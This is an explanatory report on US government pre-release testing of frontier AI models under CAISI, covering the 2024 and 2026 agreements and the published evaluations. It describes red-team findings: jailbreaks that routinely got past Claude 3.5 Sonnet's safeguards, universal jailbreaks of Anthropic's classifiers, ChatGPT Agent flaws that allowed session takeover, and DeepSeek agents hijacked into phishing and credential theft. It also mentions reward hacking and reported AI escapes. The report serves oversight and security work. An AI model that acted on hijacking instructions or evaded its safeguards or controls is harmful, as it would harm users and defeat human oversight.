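# The May 2026 agreements for US government testing of AI models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release

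## What pre-release testing is and who does it

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office of the US Commerce Department, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let it test their new AI models before releasing them to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, and all five companies take part voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails. The announcement came within weeks of the stir over Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking worried officials and companies, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

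The models being tested are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2024 is ordinary now. In a pre-deployment evaluation, people outside the company that built a model test it before the company releases it, while the company can still add a filter, retrain the model or delay the release. After release, people are already using the model, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can then download and run), nobody can recall it. CAISI also tests models after release, but it needs the companies to give it access before then.

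### Ability and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. A safeguard test measures whether the model's training, and the filters and monitoring around it, stop it from doing dangerous things for the wrong person. Testers can't measure both with a single score, because a model's safeguards can be strong or weak however capable it is.

A chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) called DualChem produced both kinds of result. The company Scale AI built it with the testing office, by then called CAISSI, and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on matters such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, where the same knowledge could serve good or bad purposes. On capability, the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were generally right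 about half the time, and the best reached about 67%.

In the safeguard tests, models usually answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Testers worry about "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. The 67% is only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice with the right answer to a chemistry question still has to get hold of materials and make the reaction work. Scale also has a business building tests for governments, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, which holds no matter who wrote the test. A model trained on the questions can score well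 without having the ability, which is a good reason for a government to keep some questions private.

CAISI concentrates on three areas of risk, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's official page, gives as examples of "demonstrable risks". In each, a tester is trying to find out something fairly specific:

- Cyber: can the model find unknown flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and automate the steps of an attack?
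- Biological: can it design molecules or guide laboratory work well enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin?
- Chemical: can it help a person without the training to make a chemical weapon?

The three examples in the official wording do not include an AI system escaping its developer's control, but the phrase "such as" leaves room for it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that reports of such escapes caused alarm in September 2026. The office also has a team for the security of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says the team's subjects include the hijacking of agents by outsiders and "reward hacking", where a model earns a good score by exploiting how it is measured.

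### Why testers want the safeguards off

A low score can be falsely reassuring if the model refused most of the tasks. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks, and it refuses 90, attempts the other 10 and solves 8. Its score is 8%, but a version without refusals would solve 80 tasks if it did as well on the rest as on the 10 it tried.

The ten tasks the model attempted may not be typical of the full 100. The model may have attempted them because they looked harmless, and they may have looked harmless because they were easy. In that case, it might be able to complete only 30 or 40 of the 100. The first run alone gives 8 successes, 2 failures and 90 tasks not attempted, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 98. Testers can narrow that range by running the same tasks on a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model from which the developer has removed some or all of the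 safeguards.

Testers need the higher figure as well as the 8% because safeguards can fail, even though the public will only get the guarded model. People find wordings that get past a model's refusals (a practice called jailbreaking), and a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Testers can use the higher figure to judge how bad things could get when that happens, and so how strong the safeguards have to be. A jailbreak would hardly matter if the unguarded copy solved only 9 tasks, but if it solved 80, preventing misuse would depend a good deal on the filters.

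The right test therefore depends on the tasks. Scale's materials describe earlier chemistry benchmarks as focused on openly harmful requests, which a guarded model is most likely to refuse, so refusals would largely determine the score. The models mostly answered DualChem's ambiguous questions, so refusals probably distorted its accuracy figures much less.

Outsiders cannot make a version of a closed model with reduced safeguards, and an ordinary account gives access only to the guarded product. The developer can easily switch off a filter that runs alongside the model. Refusals that come from training are part of the model itself, so to remove them the developer has to retrain it or hand over a copy from before that training. In NIST's 5 May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI reported that developers "frequently" supply models with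 reduced or removed safeguards, but did not name the companies that do so.

CAISI needs no agreement to test Chinese models with public weights, since it can download and alter them. It has evaluated several, including models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. It depends most on developers' goodwill when testing the closed models of American companies.

### Agreements without a statute behind them

CAISI can ask a company for early access but cannot legally require it. A spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements to Axios as "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, is a written statement of how two parties will cooperate, and it usually isn't legally binding. If a company with an MOU released its next model without showing it to the government first, the government could object but would probably have no legal case. NIST referred to the three new arrangements only as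 "agreements".

No US statute requires developers to submit models to this office. The presidential order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity also asks leading developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily (Insurance Journal, 2026). Several bills would make testing mandatory, but none has become law. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making testing a condition of going to market, though under a programme at the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. There were three more proposals by 4 December 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing, inside the companies,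 while the other two would leave it to independent organisations.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that CAISI's duties are not in any statute, and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to it. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to put the office into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but according to Transformer it would mostly let the office continue its current work with somewhat more money.

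One reason a company would hand over an unreleased model is to get expertise it can't easily buy. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who advise on national-security tests of AI and may take part in them. A private testing firm would struggle to offer the same. The companies do seem to value this expertise. ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, though OpenAI may also prefer CAISI to a regulator with powers.

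### The office and the agencies around it

CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards, and officially reports to NIST's director. It has premises in Washington and San Francisco and six teams, none of which was hiring when NIST last updated its careers page on 30 September 2026. The office has had three names:

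- US AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 to June 2025
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from 3 June 2025
- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from about the end of September 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the June 2025 name change, which dropped the word "safety", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted. The newest name reflects a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. In recent government documents, "SI systems" means AI systems.

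On its current page for the office, NIST sets out six duties. Put into ordinary terms, the office is to:

1. write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, with other parts of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as the three above;
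3. lead assessments of what American and adversary systems can do, of the adoption of foreign systems, and of the state of international competition;
4. lead assessments of the security flaws and foreign influence that could come with using adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other hidden behaviour;
5. coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and on the evaluations themselves;
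6. represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international standards.

Testing American models makes up half of one of the office's six duties and part of another. None of the six gives the office power to approve a model, delay it or order a repair. It can only report a worrying result to the developer and the rest of the government. The second and sixth duties also conflict a little, because the same staff must look for dangers in American models and argue abroad against rules for them. That need not corrupt a test, but a critic of the office's independence would raise it first.

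Under the second duty on the current list, the office leads only unclassified work. It can evidently take part in classified work too, since NIST wrote in May that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Much of the classified work falls to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director is one of three officials responsible for a classified process to measure the hacking ability of advanced models, according to a letter in which Senator Budd's office (2026) urged the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together.

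That letter went to Sean Cairncross, who leads the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates US cybersecurity policy. In the spring of 2026, Lutnick invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

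CAISI's closest foreign counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It dates from 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, and the two have a memorandum of understanding to share research and testing. The British institute is much larger, though estimates of the gap differ. ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15 million for 2026, because it included half of a two-year government loan, and reported that the British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both accounts imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

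## 2024: the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The office that tests these models started as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Within days, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the institute inside NIST, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The following June, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, set out a plan in *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) for the government to be able to test frontier models directly, starting with abilities that could threaten national security, and to share its findings with the developers. This went beyond what the order had asked of the companies.

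### What the 2023 order required

Under the order, developers told the government what their own safety tests had found. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require continuing reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security. Companies had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack;
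- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model or try to make it do harm, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and self-replication. The interim wording covered testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had not tested for these dangers apparently had no tests to report.

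The duty applied, at least at first, to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days at its theoretical top speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

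Reporting was compulsory because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had complied by notifying the department of red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, and in September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

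The order also told the Department of Energy to build its own tools for evaluating AI, but the reporting duty did not involve any government testing. This is an easy mistake to make. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) carries a correction on exactly this point: developers had to submit their internal results, and the government was not going to run independent tests. (The corrected story still calls the office CAISI, its later name.)

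President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The voluntary agreements with the companies remained in effect, though CAISI later renegotiated them.

### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. The institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. It would also research with the companies how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

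NIST's announcement did not define a major model, set a minimum time for testing, or commit the companies to acting on the feedback. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the deals came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. That push may have made the companies more willing to sign, since they could cite voluntary testing in response.

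Eight weeks later, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for testing, which remained voluntary. The institute was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the finding and recommendations to the developer, but the memorandum gave it no power to block the model's release.

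### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first model tested was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Newer models have long since surpassed both models and every score below, but the tests are still worth some attention because the two governments published them in detail.

The American and British institutes ran separate tests on each model during a limited period of access and gave the developer their findings before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out four weeks after the model was released, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days after o1. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its o1 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) but did not include the results.

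Both exercises covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

In the hacking tasks, a model worked as an agent on a virtual computer and had to break into something to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". The Americans used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. They gave the model ten attempts at each and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The British used 47 tasks, including 32 they had developed privately, and graded them by the skill a person would need. An "apprentice" task, for example, was one for someone with one to three years of professional experience.

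For AI development, the American institute asked the models to improve small machine-learning systems and scored them from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result). The British tasks included repairing faulty servers and answering questions by browsing the web. The table gives the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
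| UK: apprentice-level hacking | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning systems | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Most of these gaps are small. The Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five solved instead of four. Only o1's 45% on the American challenges stands out. The margins of error are wide, at about 8 points either way, but o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography.

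The two columns can't be compared with each other, because the institutes changed their methods between the tests. They ran the upgraded Sonnet again as a comparison model for o1, and its scores moved. In the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes abbreviated their names, it scored 57% on machine learning and 36% on apprentice-level hacking. In the technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), it scored 49% and 46%. The British had 13 apprentice-level tasks by then instead of 14, and the Americans had changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. Chance will have played a part too. Whatever the mix of causes, the same model moved by 8 to 10 points, about as much as most of the gaps in the table. (The o1 report's summary also gives o1 itself 46% on the apprentice tasks, while its results section and NIST's announcement give 36%.)

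In biology, only the American institute published results. It used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that PhD-level experts had also answered. Sonnet did worse than the experts in most categories. With bioinformatics software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 with similar tools came close to the experts' scores. When the testers made some questions open-ended, o1 and most of the other models generally did worse, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had raised their scores. Some of the drop came from strict marking, though. For example, o1 lost a point for answering 380 when the answer key had 379.

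None of these tests measured whether the models could help someone make a weapon. The testers said they had examined only Sonnet's practical research skills, not its knowledge of biological weapons. They wrote that they remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk.

The British institute also had people work alongside Sonnet on three hacking tasks to see how much help it needed. In one, the model consistently found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints. In another, it failed to write a working attack even after testers gave it the right method and an outline of the code. Three tasks are a very small sample, but they come closer than the percentages to showing how much the model could help a real attacker.

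The safeguard results were much worse for Anthropic. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, and in most cases Sonnet gave answers it should have refused to give. The UK institute, which also had private jailbreaks, found that it could "routinely" get around the safeguards. The institutes added that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers may have further protections outside the model. They did not report a safeguard test for o1, and the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

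That early version also often made errors when using tools or formatting its output, so the staff adapted their software, ran the full set of tests, found more bugs, and ran everything again. The British institute concluded that it could not assess "the ceiling of capabilities" for o1 in the time it had. The institute's tasks could not have measured very high capabilities anyway, because most were at the two lowest skill levels, only two were at expert level, and none matched the skills of a state's hackers. This mattered little while models were still failing most of the apprentice tasks, but it would matter for a much stronger model.

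### Why the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce

Other government agencies helped the institute test o1. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of the models' hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

All four bodies had seats on the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute had announced on 20 November 2024, the day after it published the Sonnet results. The name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The institute chaired it, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed the first members:

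- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, one of which was Pacific Northwest, as PNNL (2024) announced;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The institute needed these agencies because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Its own staff could score a hacking puzzle by checking whether the model had found the flag. But a tester may need to know classified facts to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct and whether it goes beyond what is already public.

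The October memorandum had already divided the work this way. The institute led unclassified testing, the NSA was to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Department of Energy was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to finish testing a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, with changes that might improve its performance. Agencies that ran tests had another 30 days to share the results with the institute.

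The taskforce's members would coordinate this work by developing new tests together, carrying out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, and lending one another experts and equipment. The taskforce also covered critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Short tests and no power to delay

Even before the US agreements, some critics thought outside testers were getting too little access. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the original version released in June 2024, compared Anthropic unfavourably with DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. After the joint report on the upgraded model, the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* described "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results. The group, which campaigned for AI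 regulation, took these results as a sign of how important the institute's work was.

In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that users would probably find ways to get more out of the model, and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly, than the testers had in the short time available. They planned to run longer tests after release, which the agreements allowed. This is reasonable for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can still add protections, but these come too late to prevent any harm done in the meantime.

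They did not ask for the power to delay releases, and both technical reports warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before it released Sonnet. If those findings included the jailbreaks, as seems likely, the company released the model knowing that government testers had got past its safeguards.

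Delaying Sonnet's release would have been hard to justify, because it was only slightly more capable than models already available, which also had weak safeguards. But comparing a new model with those already on the market doesn't show how much risk is too much, because each model could be a little more dangerous than the last and still look acceptable beside it.

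## 2025 to early 2026: a new name, a new mandate and renegotiated agreements

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, ending the companies' duty to report. After that, the voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were the government's main way of learning about models before release. The director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. Axios later wrote of "significant changes" at the institute early in Trump's term, when people expected it to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration.

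### What Lutnick dropped, kept and added

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is hard to tell which standards he meant, because the institute had never had the power to restrict anyone.

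Lutnick also gave the office the six duties it still has. The table compares them with the institute's role under the 2024 agreements and Biden's national security memorandum.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Voluntary agreements, with tests before and after release | Voluntary agreements, with unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security |
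| Risks | Safety risks in general, starting with national security | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Remedies | Research on reducing risks; suggestions to developers | Guidelines and voluntary standards for security |
| Other agencies | Chair of the TRAINS Taskforce | Coordination with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign models | Absent from the 2024 agreements | Assess their abilities, spread, security flaws and political influence |
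| Foreign governments | Work with the British institute on safety improvements | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; seek US dominance of standards |

On paper, the testing of American models hardly changed: it was still voluntary, and hacking and biology were still among its main subjects.

Lutnick dropped the broader language about safety. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) had described the first agreements as part of NIST's work towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) had reported that the joint research would cover "capabilities and safety risks". The new list aims at security and focuses on "demonstrable" risks. Hacking is easy to demonstrate because testers can see whether a model has broken into the test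 system. It is less clear how anyone would demonstrate a danger that current models are too weak to cause, so staff might have trouble justifying research on one.

Half of the six duties now concerned other countries, including their AI models, their position in the AI race and their regulation of American companies. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported the opposite view, that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name. Both views were partly right. CAISI kept testing American models that summer, in some ways more thoroughly than before, but its most prominent publication that year was about China.

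### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended actions for federal agencies. CAISI has a part in more than a dozen of them, according to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The most important for testing were to:

- lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, together with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
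- assess the use of adversaries' AI systems in American infrastructure and the wider economy, including the possibility of backdoors;
- study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the evaluations "as appropriate";
- help American developers protect their technology from hackers, insiders and other threats;
- write guidelines so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

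Although CAISI was a small office, it also had lesser roles in standards for high-security data centres, the response to AI incidents, intelligence gathering on foreign AI projects, and a research programme on how models work and how to control them.

The White House argued for testing American models on the grounds that the United States was ahead, so the risks in its models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. By that reasoning, a test is worth running even if the developer fixes nothing, because the government learns what it will have to defend against.

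The White House gave CAISI no new powers, however, and left the decision to release a model with open or closed weights "fundamentally up to the developer". The only evaluations the plan asked CAISI to publish were those of Chinese models. Whether the public would hear about dangers in American models depended on CAISI, its superiors and its agreements with the companies.

### Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Claude

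On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two governments. The work they described was closer to a long collaboration than to the short tests of 2024.

In July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the CAISI team used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way around them that worked about half the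 time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

In this case, a government test clearly led to a repair. But the team seems to have found the flaws after OpenAI had released the product, so the public was exposed to them for a while. Early access helped mainly by letting the testers learn the system before they attacked the public version.

The work with Anthropic was mostly about its "constitutional classifiers", filters that try to spot and block jailbreaks. Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute several versions to attack, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found weaknesses both before and after release. Some let attackers mislead the filters, and others let disguised harmful requests through. The testers also found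 "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of dangerous request.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, so the company redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. When it published its account, it was still using a more recent universal jailbreak to improve its defences. Unlike OpenAI, it did not say how long any of the fixes had taken.

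Anthropic gave the testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. It also gave them documents about the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the filters' scores while they worked. The teams were in touch every day at critical times. Real attackers have none of this access, so some of the weaknesses the testers found would have been much harder for an outsider to find. The exercise was therefore a good way to find things to fix, though it is a poor measure of how easily criminals could have bypassed the safeguards.

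According to OpenAI, the British institute, rather than CAISI, tested its safeguards against biological misuse. The testing began in May 2025, continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The British testers thought the full system was substantially stronger by the end. Anthropic mostly referred to "government red-teamers" without saying which government they worked for.

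NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (25 September 2025) credited the improvements to CAISI's research with the British and presented the work as a task from the Action Plan. But much of the work predated the plan, as NIST wrote that CAISI had been helping developers in this area for a year.

The details come from the companies, which had an interest in looking cooperative and chose what to disclose. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given in-depth access, including to private tools and safeguard details, but referred readers to their posts for the findings.

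### When the agreements changed

CAISI also renegotiated its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither side has published the new texts. NIST mentioned the change on 5 May 2026 when it announced the agreements with the three other companies, writing that the earlier partnerships now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. The Commerce spokesperson who told Axios about "updated MOUs" added only that the partnerships were ongoing.

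Neither gave a date. The parties had settled the new terms by 5 May 2026, and presumably after 23 July 2025 if the terms reflect the Action Plan. Two sources are weak evidence for the early part of that period. BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI*, a 2024 news story updated in August 2025, refers to "new Memoranda of Understanding" with both companies. The update may be a loose description of the 2024 memoranda, and nothing from NIST or the companies confirms it. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had "recently expanded" its partnership to cover product security, but the two sides could have done that without signing anything new.

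MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* correctly reports that CAISI's predecessor announced the agreements in August 2024 and that CAISI renegotiated them later. Some reports date the partnerships to September 2025, probably because of the publicity that month. Readers could easily mistake NIST's page of 25 September for the announcement of a deal, though it contained no new agreement. Some trade coverage of the original deals appeared in September 2024, which may have added to the confusion.

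The important terms are not public. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI now gets more time with each model, whether the companies have promised to provide versions without safeguards, whether they have to respond to CAISI's findings, or who decides what CAISI may publish. Given the new mandate, the memoranda may focus more on national security and less on general safety research, but this is a guess. The deep access of 2025 doesn't show that the terms changed, because the companies could have given it voluntarily under the old ones.

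### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had caused a stir in Washington in January. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first comprehensive comparison by a US government agency of DeepSeek with American frontier models.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some were public tests of programming, science and mathematics, and others were private tests CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), the testers downloaded the models' weights instead of using DeepSeek's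 online service. All these models are now well behind the frontier.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave these main results:

- **Performance:** the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
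- **Hijacking:** agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- **Jailbreaking:** with a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
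- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests could not support claims that broad, because all four American models came from the two companies that had testing agreements with CAISI. Google's models were not tested, and neither was xAI's Grok, which had a record of producing misinformation and hateful language, as Hansen pointed out in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. CAISI also left out DeepSeek's V3.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, but this is understandable because an experimental version had only come out that week.

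Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* went much further, calling the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes open models with the refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his points are good. CAISI reported no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. In December, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* likewise found no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. Outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks, though there are good reasons to keep the questions secret. And CAISI tested the models for Chinese bias but not for American bias.

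Hartford also accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends a person's data to China, and running the downloaded model at home, which doesn't. He invited readers to run the model and watch their network traffic, which would indeed show no data leaving the machine. But an agent needs access to email or the web to be useful, and an attacker who hijacks it can use that access wherever the model runs. CAISI tested the downloaded weights, so its hijacking result applies to people who run the model themselves.

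The jailbreaking result matters less for them, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The 94% is more of a problem for a business that puts the model in a public product and counts on it to refuse. Hartford blamed DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety training and complained that CAISI had compared it with no other open models. That isn't quite true, because gpt-oss has open weights too. But with only one such model in the comparison, and no Llama or Mistral, it's hard to say whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or typical of open models at the time. (Stanford HAI repeated the 12-fold figure as a result about jailbreaking, but it was about hijacking.)

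Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and Senator Budd (2026) later praised such research for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In late 2025 CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST reported that it was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, so the language of a test can change the result a great deal. DeepSeek's cost disadvantage had disappeared by 2026, when CAISI tested V4 and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on most of the benchmarks in the cost comparison.

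### Testing for federal buyers

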